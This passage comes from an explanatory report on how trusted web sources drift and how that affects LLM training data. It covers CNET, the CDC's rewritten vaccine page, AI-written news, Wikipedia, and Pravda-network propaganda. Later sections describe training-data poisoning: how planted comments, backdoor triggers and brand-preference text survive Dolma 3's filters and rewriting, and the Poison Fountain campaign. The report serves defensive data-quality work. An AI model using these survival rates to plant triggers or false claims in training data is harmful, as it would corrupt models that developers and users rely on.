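The team also has to decide whether to apply a dated rating by the crawl date or the date shown on the page. The crawl date is safer, as with TUAW's rebuilt archive, because a later copy may include changes made under the new owner. Pipelines that keep the latest copy of each duplicated page, as Olmo 3's does, make a dated rating less useful because they can discard the copy from before a sale. For CNET, it would be safer to keep the last copy from before the sale. Later crawls may not have the article, because Red Ventures began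 deleting thousands of old ones in 2023.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, has weaknesses as a guide for training data. According to its introduction, it covers only sources that people have argued about repeatedly, so a small site can become unreliable without ever getting an entry. Its editors also judge whether a source can support a factual claim in an encyclopedia, which is a narrower question than whether its text is worth training on. The ratings also lag behind events. Editors downgraded CNET in February 2023, soon after the press reports but more than two years after the sale. The publisher Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024, but a 2025 copy of the list still has the low rating, with a note that the reasons for it may no longer apply.

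Even so, the editors record the reasons for their ratings, which few data teams seem to do. For BuzzFeed News, which closed in 2023, some editors advise more caution with articles published after staff layoffs in January 2019. A data team could use such a note to decide which years to check, even if it disagreed with the rating.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Official bodies can also change the positions they publish on their sites. On 19 November 2025, the CDC, the US public health agency, rewrote a web page where it had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. In the new text, the agency described that statement as "not an evidence-based claim". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the change the latest move by the US health department, under Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to revisit long-held scientific consensus on the safety of vaccines and other medicines.

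The agency said it made the change because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Rudy (2025) reports in *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* that the agency also wrote that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. According to Patient Care (2025), a magazine for doctors, the page announced a "comprehensive assessment" of the causes of autism, including possible biological mechanisms.

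Medical and autism organisations rejected this. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), published a week later while the new wording was still up, called the new claim false. It cited nearly three decades of research, with dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people, that had repeatedly found no causal link. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said the change promoted false information.

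The agency and its critics disagree partly about what counts as evidence. No number of studies can rule out every conceivable effect in every child, so by the agency's new standard almost no statement that a medicine doesn't cause something would be evidence-based. Scientists normally ask whether studies large enough to detect a meaningful effect have found one. Drug Topics' *CDC Updates Web Page* (2025) notes that the studies from 1991 to 2021 that the CDC reviewed found no conclusive evidence of a link. The agency took this to mean that the question was open, while its critics considered it alongside the large studies that had looked for a link and found none.

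An allowlist rule that accepted every .gov page would have accepted both the old page and the new one. So would a narrower rule that accepted only the CDC's main website, although that rule would have kept out the subdomain hijacked in February 2025. The agency controlled the page throughout and published the new text deliberately. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. A program that compared only page titles would have detected almost no change.

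The effect on a dataset depends on when its crawls took place. Olmo 3's crawls ended in December 2024, so they can contain only the earlier wording. A dataset built from crawls from before and after the change may contain two CDC pages that contradict each other, and one built only from later crawls may not contain the old version.

Dropping the whole site would be a poor response, because the CDC also publishes disease statistics and other material that this change did not affect. The new page accurately records what the agency said in November 2025, which a model may need to know, but it is a poor guide to whether vaccines cause autism. A data team could keep the page, labeled with its date and the agency's name, and make sure that the scientific evidence is well represented elsewhere in the dataset. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* quotes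 a researcher who expected more unreliable statements from the CDC, so it would also be sensible to check the agency's other pages on disputed subjects.

This change happened in a single day. Drift is often gradual, but a data team can't count on that.

### Machine-written text in newspapers

CNET's experiment involved one site and a few dozen articles, but by 2025 AI-written text was common in American newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

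AI use varied widely among newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% in smaller ones. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's papers were below 1%. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. The team suspected machine translation might explain this, so they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again. Translation usually lowered the AI score, so it probably wasn't the main reason.

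Ownership therefore seems useful for a data team to record. Two local papers may look alike and have similar link ranks, yet differ more than tenfold in how much machine-written text they publish. Readers would rarely know, since only seven of 200 flagged articles sampled from different newspapers disclosed the use of AI.

Machine-written text can be good. Weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic, and a program can write an accurate one from good data. But the team checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and found at least one made-up claim in 41% of them, compared with 5% of 100 articles labelled human-written. Typical errors were invented quotations and wrong statistics.

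If these figures hold for the whole collection, about 2.1% of all articles are AI-generated and contain a made-up claim, and about 4.5% are human-written and contain one. Leaving aside the mixed articles, removing every AI-generated article would remove only about a third of the faulty ones. The estimate is rough because each sample had only 100 articles, but it suggests that a data team should check claims as well as authorship.

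The team also found a reporter who seemed to have republished old stories in new, AI-assisted versions. One had first appeared in 2021.

### How far to trust the detectors

Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Pangram, so Pangram's error rates deserve a closer look. The company reports that the program wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles. Another research team, cited by Russell and colleagues, measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, almost all before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at 0.10%, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged newspaper articles would be false alarms.

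Much less is known about the AI-written articles that a detector misses. If a detector catches a fraction $t$ of AI-written articles and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, then it will flag a share $q$ of a collection, and the true share of AI-written articles is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

For the newspapers, $q$ is 9.1% and $f$ is about 0.1%. If Pangram caught every AI-written article, the true share would be 9.0%. If it caught only 70%, an illustrative figure, the true share would be 12.9%. So the 9.1% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, if mixed articles count as AI-written.

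Detectors may miss a lot of machine-written text when people use chatbots for small writing tasks. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Wikipedia text. Earlier tests mostly asked a language model to write a whole article from a title, but surveys suggest that Wikipedia's editors more often use models to continue a paragraph, summarise an article or make a biased sentence neutral. The team had six models do these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, producing about 153,000 texts to compare with human ones.

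Four popular detectors were right more than 93% of the time on whole articles written from a title. On the realistic editing jobs, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would have given about 50%. Detectors trained on these jobs did better, averaging about 80% to 92% on paragraphs and summaries, but only about 65% on single rewritten sentences. A detector trained on one kind of job did poorly on the others. Pangram wasn't among the detectors tested, so these results don't contradict the newspaper study. But a data team can't assume a detector's advertised accuracy will hold on text that people and chatbots have written together.

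### Machine-written text on Wikipedia

The most widely cited estimate for English Wikipedia is that about 5% of new articles may be AI-generated. It comes from a 2024 paper by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) notes that the estimate relies on GPTZero, another commercial detector. The researchers had set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so the formula above gives a true share of about 4% if the detectors caught every AI-generated article, and nearly 7% if they caught only 60%. The estimate covers new articles in 2024, so it is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, where most articles are much older.

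Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, has examined such articles more closely. Its staff ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, which flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's launch. Staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand. They expected made-up sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information.

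These articles would mostly pass an automated check that their citations exist and lead to reputable publications, so data teams can't rely on that check. Someone has to read the sources to find the problem. Wiki Education's staff thought most of the text they removed had looked acceptable at first glance.

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline that bans adding text from chatbots, except for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. Wiki Education began warning its own participants in autumn 2025, and the share of student work that Pangram flags has since fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The organisation admits it has no good way to count the AI text that Pangram misses, so some of the fall may come from students who learned to disguise their use of AI.

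### Smaller Wikipedias

The share of machine-made text is much higher in some other languages, and much of it is older than ChatGPT. Volunteers have long used simple programs called bots to create short articles from databases. More than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), and one user generated over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

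The result depends heavily on which articles one counts. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked the edit histories of 889 articles on a chosen set of concepts, in many languages, for signs of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. It flagged only 13% of the Vietnamese articles. Bots tend to write about places and species rather than widely discussed ideas, which probably explains much of the difference. Swahili had the highest rate, at 41.5% (44 of 106 articles), while most European languages were at or below 7%. The method relied on tags and usernames, so it would have missed translations pasted in from other programs.

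Volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained passages made this way. These are estimates rather than measurements, but they come from people who know the languages, who are probably better judges here than a detector trained mostly on English.

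The "doom spiral" in the headline is a feedback loop. Translation programs learn a small language largely from its Wikipedia because there is little other text. If that text is full of bad machine translations, the programs learn the mistakes, and people then use the programs to add more bad articles. A single human author caused a similar problem on Scots Wikipedia, but a translation program can produce bad text much faster.

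Translation can also introduce errors into large Wikipedia editions. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that translators working for the organisation OKA used chatbots to translate articles. English Wikipedia's editors let the work continue but agreed to block any OKA translator who received four valid warnings within six months for content that failed verification. Some of the errors could already be in a snapshot by the time a translator is blocked.

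A data team can use the edit history to find articles that bots or the translation tool created, but removing all of them could leave almost nothing in some languages. In those languages, it may be better to keep the articles that people have since substantially rewritten.

### An archive that altered its copies

Finding out how a page has changed requires an old copy of it. Russell and colleagues, for example, used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover the reporter's original stories. But an archive is also a source that its operator can change.

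Archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, stores copies of web pages at users' request. Wikipedia's editors used it widely because it kept copies of paywalled articles and pages that had disappeared. In January 2026 people noticed that its operator had added a script to the page where visitors prove that they are human. While a visitor had this page open, the script made their browser send repeated requests to a small blog whose owner was in a dispute with the operator. Flooding a site with requests from many computers can slow it down or make it unreachable.

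English Wikipedia's editors began a formal discussion about archive.today on 7 February. Many hesitated to give it up because it held the only surviving copies of some sources. On 18 February, editors found evidence that its operator had also altered archived pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, the discussion closed with a decision to deprecate archive.today, remove all links to it and eventually blacklist it (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). The decision affected more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

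One editor objected that blacklisting the site was a form of censorship. Mitchsavl replied that an operator willing to alter pages in a dispute with a small blog couldn't be trusted not to alter many more. Another editor argued that the alterations were a single case in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion had closed only about seven hours after someone reported them. Mitchsavl responded by pointing to earlier discussions of the site and to the operator's history of malicious practices. There is no evidence of widespread tampering. But readers usually can't tell an altered copy from a true one, especially if the original page is gone, so even a few known cases cast doubt on the site's other copies.

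English Wikipedia had already blacklisted the site in 2013, after someone used an unapproved bot to add links to it. It lifted that ban in 2016. Other language editions make their own decisions. French Wikipedia followed the English one in 2026, but an administrator declined a request to block the site on every Wikimedia project because that would need a wider discussion.

An altered archive copy could hide a real change in a source or suggest one that never happened. A data team can best protect itself by storing its own copy of important pages, with a cryptographic hash, at each crawl. If it has no copy from the right date, it can compare two archives run by different operators, one of which can be Common Crawl's old crawls. If the archives disagree, the team should find out why before it blames the source.

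### Pages meant to mislead or delay crawlers

Some site owners now deliberately show AI crawlers different content from what human visitors see. Their sites may still be entirely trustworthy for human readers.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a tool called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. Site owners can publish a file that tells crawlers which pages not to collect, but crawlers can ignore it. If a site's owner has turned the tool on and Cloudflare detects a crawler ignoring the file, it offers the crawler links to a series of AI-generated pages that human visitors don't see. Cloudflare reasons that the operator of a blocked crawler notices and tries something else, while a crawler that follows the decoy links wastes its time. Any visitor that follows several of these links is also almost certainly a program, which helps Cloudflare recognise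 it next time.

Cloudflare based the decoy pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so they are more likely to fill a dataset with irrelevant text than with false claims. A critic could object that the pages add more machine-written text to a web that already has a lot of it, and that a dataset would record them under the name of a site whose owner never meant to publish them. A crawler that follows site owners' instructions should rarely encounter the pages, which gives data teams a practical reason to respect those instructions.

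Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, has a more hostile purpose. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to help feed AI crawlers faulty material, such as code with subtle mistakes. They told The Register, a technology news site, that they wanted to damage machine intelligence and agreed with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that it is a threat to the human species. They didn't expect regulation to work, because they said the technology had already spread too widely. Some of them reportedly work for large American AI companies, though they have not shown this publicly.

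Even people who share the campaigners' fears might object to their method. If it worked, it would first harm the people who use the models, including programmers who never chose to take part in the dispute. Small developers and academic researchers would probably suffer more than large companies, which can afford better filters and already hold older data. Code with hidden mistakes could also make AI systems less safe, which would work against the campaign's own aim of safety.

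There seems to be no public evidence that Poison Fountain has affected any model. Its organisers were encouraged by Souly and colleagues' finding about 250 documents, but every poisoned document in that experiment taught the same simple behaviour. Mistakes that differ from page to page don't reinforce one another in the same way, and they compete with a very large amount of correct code. Making a model worse in general would probably take far more material than planting one narrow behaviour. Some of the faulty pages could still get past quality filters, as many of Graf and colleagues' planted comments did.

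Reddit users have tried something similar on a smaller scale, often as a joke. In October 2024, Londoners tired of tourists crowding their favourite restaurants began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain that many locals avoid, in the hope that search engines and chatbots would pass on the recommendation. Other users resent that Reddit sells access to their posts for AI training. But the false posts also mislead ordinary readers looking for advice.

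Within days of the posts, threads praising the chain were at the top of Google's results for London's best steak sandwich. Earlier that year, Google's AI summaries had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. In both cases, a search system found the posts and immediately showed or repeated them. This is different from a model learning a claim in training, which *Believe It or Not* suggests usually takes thousands of consistent documents.

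For a training dataset, the votes may be a bigger problem than the posts. Redditors who were in on the steakhouse joke voted for the most convincing false reviews. A pipeline that selects posts or links by score would count those votes as approval.

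## Testing what quality classifiers catch

If a trusted source becomes unreliable and nobody notices, the quality classifier is usually the last automatic check before the source's text reaches a model. The classifier scores only wording, so it can easily miss a factual error. For example, correcting one wrong figure in CNET's article on compound interest would have turned a bad explanation into a good one, but a classifier would probably have given both versions almost the same score.

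A classifier can still filter out bad text that is also badly written, as a lot of spam is. A few researchers have measured how much this filtering helps.

### Comments planted on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues followed planted text through the pipeline behind Dolma 3. They chose public comments because a comment section lets a stranger add text to a page without taking over the site. They assumed the stranger couldn't control which pages a crawler fetched or how builders filtered them.

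Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities. Each one applies only to the pages that passed the step before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{accepts comments}) \times P(\text{survives extraction}) \times P(\text{survives filtering})$$

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in stored copies of pages with comment sections with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair. When they ran the program that Dolma 3's builders used to extract plain text from web pages, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. They posted nothing on real websites.

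For the third probability, they put the pages through Dolma 3's filters:

| Filter | What it checks | Share of arriving pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rules | Blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | Likeness to examples of good text, with a separate pass mark for each topic | 47.1% |

Together, the filters let through 5.5% of the pages. The overall result is

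$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. This is the chance that text aimed at a random page from the crawl would end up in the dataset. It is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is 0.067%, but planted text would reach that level only if somebody commented on every page that allows it.

The quality classifier removed a smaller share of the pages it received than either of the other filters did. The language filter presumably removed mostly pages in other languages, so it doesn't protect a team that collects text in those languages.

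When the team ran the same test with the pages' natural comments left in place, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, so more than nine in ten failed even without planted text. Planting a comment lowered a page's chance of survival by only about a quarter. If the filters had detected the planted text, almost none of the pages containing it would have passed.

For a trusted source, the relative drop from 7.2% to 5.5%, about a quarter, is more useful than either figure alone. Pages from a well-edited site probably pass the filters much more often than random pages with comments. If planted text again made the filters reject only a quarter of the pages that would otherwise pass, most of the altered pages would get through.

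The filters score whole documents, which probably explains much of this result. A comment of under 40 words makes little difference to the score of a long article. Graf and colleagues suggest that builders remove comments before scoring a page, or filter them separately. That would help with comments, but not with a site whose own articles have become unreliable.

The 0.13% figure is probably too high for real websites. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, only about 23% let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the overall figure to about 0.03%. Some sites also have spam protection that the team couldn't see in the stored copies. But many sites let anyone open an account.

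The result also comes from a single pipeline. A stricter pipeline might let less through, and the large AI companies run their own crawlers, which may reach different pages.

Sometimes the way web pages work keeps planted text out of a dataset before it reaches the quality classifier. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text advertisements. Most of the slots were empty because the visitor's browser normally runs a script to fetch the advertisement, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. Even when the team used a crawler that does, they found no text written by advertisers.

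### The effect on models

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments would affect models trained on them. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3's web text, with a small share of planted text mixed in. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. The team then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often it gave the statement favouring the promoted company the higher probability.

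A model trained without planted text should choose each company about half the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way chose the promoted company 52.5% of the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this rose to 71.5%.

The team then instruction-tuned all the models, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, using data with no planted text. The table shows the percentage-point shift towards the promoted company compared with a clean model of the same size.

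| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, planted tokens making up 0.001% of the training data had a much larger effect on the bigger models. The team trained these models on more text, so the same share gave the largest model about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding about absolute numbers.

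Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the two largest models. A shift of two or three points could be close to chance, since the team used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. The result is encouraging, but all these models are tiny compared with current chatbots, and the planted text concerned only a mild preference between brands. The team also compared probabilities rather than reading what the models wrote. It is unclear whether tuning would remove a false claim about a subject the tuning data never mentions.

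### Nonsense and false claims

Quality filters did much better in another experiment. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for dataset owners to prove that a company trained a model on their data. An owner adds specially made texts to the dataset, which teach any model trained on it to give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appears in the texts. The method worked even when the texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and it did no measurable harm to the model's scores on standard tests.

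The team then ran the texts through a quality classifier made by the chip company NVIDIA, which rated them all low quality. The team also reports that a perplexity filter would catch the texts, but gives no figure for ordinary text, so that result is harder to judge.

The texts were strings of unrelated words and fragments, and the team had not tried to disguise them. A person would also have rejected them at a glance. The planted comments in Dolma 3's pipeline were fluent English, and each was a small part of a longer page. The two teams also used different classifiers, which may explain some of the difference in results.

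Rewriting produces a similar split. Some builders use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Share in which it survived |
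|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the question | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

A paraphrase is meant to keep a passage's meaning and change its wording. The rewriting model dropped random characters because they have no meaning. It usually dropped triggers for the same reason, since a trigger is an odd string that adds nothing to the sense of a sentence. Clear claims about two companies do carry meaning, and about two-thirds of them survived.

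Rewriting would therefore probably remove most of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, which paired a trigger with gibberish. It would do little against a false statement in a normal sentence, and may even make it look more trustworthy, because the rewritten text reads like an encyclopedia. Rewriting protects a model only if the builders leave the original pages out of the training mix.

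Filters and rewriting can catch the oddly formed text that some attacks need. But the rewritten CDC page and the Croatian Wikipedia's version of history were readable prose, which a quality classifier would probably have accepted.

### The Pravda network in training data

Besides experimenting with planted comments, researchers have looked for a real propaganda campaign in training data. The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites and found that they mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers.

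These sites are a useful test of quality classifiers because their articles are fluent and look like news. They are not an example of drift, since data teams never trusted them.

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's English-language site. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are still a tiny part of the crawl, and model developers may remove many of them before training. DFRLab expects the articles to affect future models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy, but a count of stored pages can't show that they will.

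Openly state-run media supply far more text than Pravda. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched a database of state media outlets against FineWeb and found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets that had passed its filters. That is more than 200 times the number of Pravda articles in the unfiltered crawl. The comparison is rough because the count covers twelve years and includes copies of the same article from different crawls. FineWeb also relies mainly on mechanical rules, so the figure provides little evidence about quality classifiers.

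Li and colleagues also found that government-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages in FineWeb rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from state media with editorial independence, such as the BBC. The rise didn't depend on any outlet changing its content, and much of it in later years came from independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but its share was much higher in some other languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. A filter can choose only among the pages that a crawler collects, and those may become more one-sided as reputable publishers withdraw.

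In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched the high-quality and low-quality parts of NVIDIA's filtered Nemotron dataset for documents from 306 web domains associated with the Pravda network. The search found 30 such documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Taken at face value, this means the quality filter favored propaganda.

There is probably a more innocent explanation. If the list of domains included ordinary news outlets, the classifier may have given real journalism a high score. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and ordinary news outlets in Ukraine and Slovakia have "Pravda" in their names. In Common Crawl, the same search also found thousands of documents from 2013, long before most of the network's sites existed. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda and didn't analyse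 any in English. To settle the question, somebody would have to check the list and read a sample of the high-scoring pages.

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, provides better evidence that filters let propaganda through. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages that the company trained mostly on public datasets whose makers had already filtered them. Tilde used blocklists to remove the Pravda network and Russian outlets under EU sanctions, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

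The team sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and dropped the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The team argues that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so web text about them mostly reflects the state's view.

The method removes independent Russian journalism and ordinary history along with the propaganda, and Bergmanis and colleagues accept that the model may miss social and cultural nuances as a result. They haven't tested whether the filtering made the model's answers less biased. Like a quality classifier, a topic filter also can't tell a reliable article from an unreliable one on the same subject.

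### The dispute over chatbots

A chatbot can pick up propaganda from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering a question. Filtering the training data affects only the first source.

Nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network has influenced a model through training. DFRLab looked for signs of memorisation in Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open model, by giving it the first sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued with the original text. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data.

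It tested older material instead. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The article made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had stored it at least 17 times in 2023. The model didn't reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have seen each article too few times to memorise it. A model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about the subject.

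The evidence for a training effect is stronger for Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained an existing 13-billion-parameter model further on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

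That experiment shows that fluent, one-sided text can change a model's answers. But it gave the model concentrated state media text at the end of training, whereas a normal dataset mixes such text with everything else. The Pravda network's known share of training data is much smaller.

Most of the public argument is about what chatbots tell their users. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that study for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones and for counting even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some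 kind of warning.

Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a lack of reliable information on a subject, rather than successful manipulation of the models. They call their study preliminary, and it used only 13 questions on a single day, which isn't enough to establish the cause.

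Their argument also doesn't rule out manipulation, because false stories deliberately published on subjects nobody else covers will look like a data void. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that spread widely enough to reach search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. A data team doesn't need to know which motive applies, because the gap in reliable text is the same either way.

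GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It chose questions that lacked mainstream coverage, and each model repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of its answers. The gap from the earlier 5% is smaller than it looks, because GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference.

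GDI also tried to stop Claude from using 191 listed sites. The number of answers with these sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, though 34 answers are too few to show a small effect. This may be because other sites carried the same claims.

The largest study points mainly to search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The figures didn't rise before the election,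 which suggests that they reflect the assistants' normal choice of sources rather than a campaign. The answers were generally factual.

The Pravda network so far looks like a smaller problem for training data than its reputation suggests. A team can block known sites by address, which is simpler and more reliable than relying on a classifier to reject them. The same claims are harder to deal with when they appear on sites that nobody has listed, including trusted ones.

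### Testing a filter with harmless text

A team can test what its own filter catches by using Graf and colleagues' method with harmless text. The team copies stored pages from sources it trusts, adds a passage to each copy, and runs the originals and the altered copies through the whole pipeline. The test runs only on the team's own computers, so nothing false appears on the web.

The passage should contain a made-up fact that couldn't mislead anyone, such as the opening date of a museum in a town that doesn't exist. An invented name makes the passage easy to find later. The name should look like an ordinary word, because a random string of characters could lower the page's score by itself and make the filter seem better than it is.

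The unaltered pages are an essential part of the test. If a filter rejects 90% of the altered pages, it may seem to work well, but it may also reject 90% of the originals. If a share $s_0$ of the original pages passes and a share $s_1$ of the altered copies passes, then the share of passing pages that the filter removes because of the added text is roughly

$$c = 1 - \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

For the planted comments in Dolma 3's pipeline, this gives $1 - 5.5/7.2$, or about 24%. The value would be near 100% if the filter caught almost all such text and near zero if it had little effect on it.

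The test needs enough pages to estimate the rejection rate precisely. If 1,000 original pages pass and the filters reject 240 of their altered copies, the rejection rate is 24%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. With 50 pages and the same rate, the margin would be about 12 points. The team should also record which filter rejected each copy, since a rule about page length may have removed text that the classifier would have accepted.

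Several kinds of text are worth testing separately. The classifier should easily catch a paragraph of random words, and if it doesn't, something is probably wrong with it. A fluent comment at the bottom of a page is a harder test. The hardest is a complete article in the source's usual style with one wrong fact, which is closest to what a trusted source might publish after a change of owner. The team should expect a quality classifier to miss nearly all of these articles, and should rely on checks of the source itself to catch them.

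Results from English pages may not hold for other languages, so each language needs its own test. Pages that the classifier scores highly are also worth including in large numbers, because pipelines like Olmo 3's repeat them several times, so a mistake on one has a larger effect.

If the filter catches too few altered copies, the team may want to raise the pass mark. The team should first count how many unaltered pages the new mark would remove, because losing a third of them to catch a few more altered copies would make the dataset worse.

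The team can also train a small model on the altered pages that passed and test whether it learned the invented facts by asking about them. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses, so the team should ask a model trained on the original pages the same questions and compare the results. The test pages must stay out of the real dataset, so the team should store them separately and search the finished dataset for the invented names before training begins.

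## Monitoring sources for change

Quality filters tend to accept fluent pages even when they are inaccurate, so a data team also has to monitor the sources themselves. It can compare a site's registration records, DNS settings, certificates and content with earlier copies. It can also monitor account behavior and wait for editors and outside reviewers to assess new material.

Some of the records are free, but their operators limit how often anyone can request them. Others come from commercial suppliers. Staff time is often the largest cost, because someone has to investigate the alarms and most changes on the web are harmless. LAION-400M alone takes its images from 5.6 million domains. Checking each domain once, for one minute, would take a reviewer more than 45 years of full-time work.

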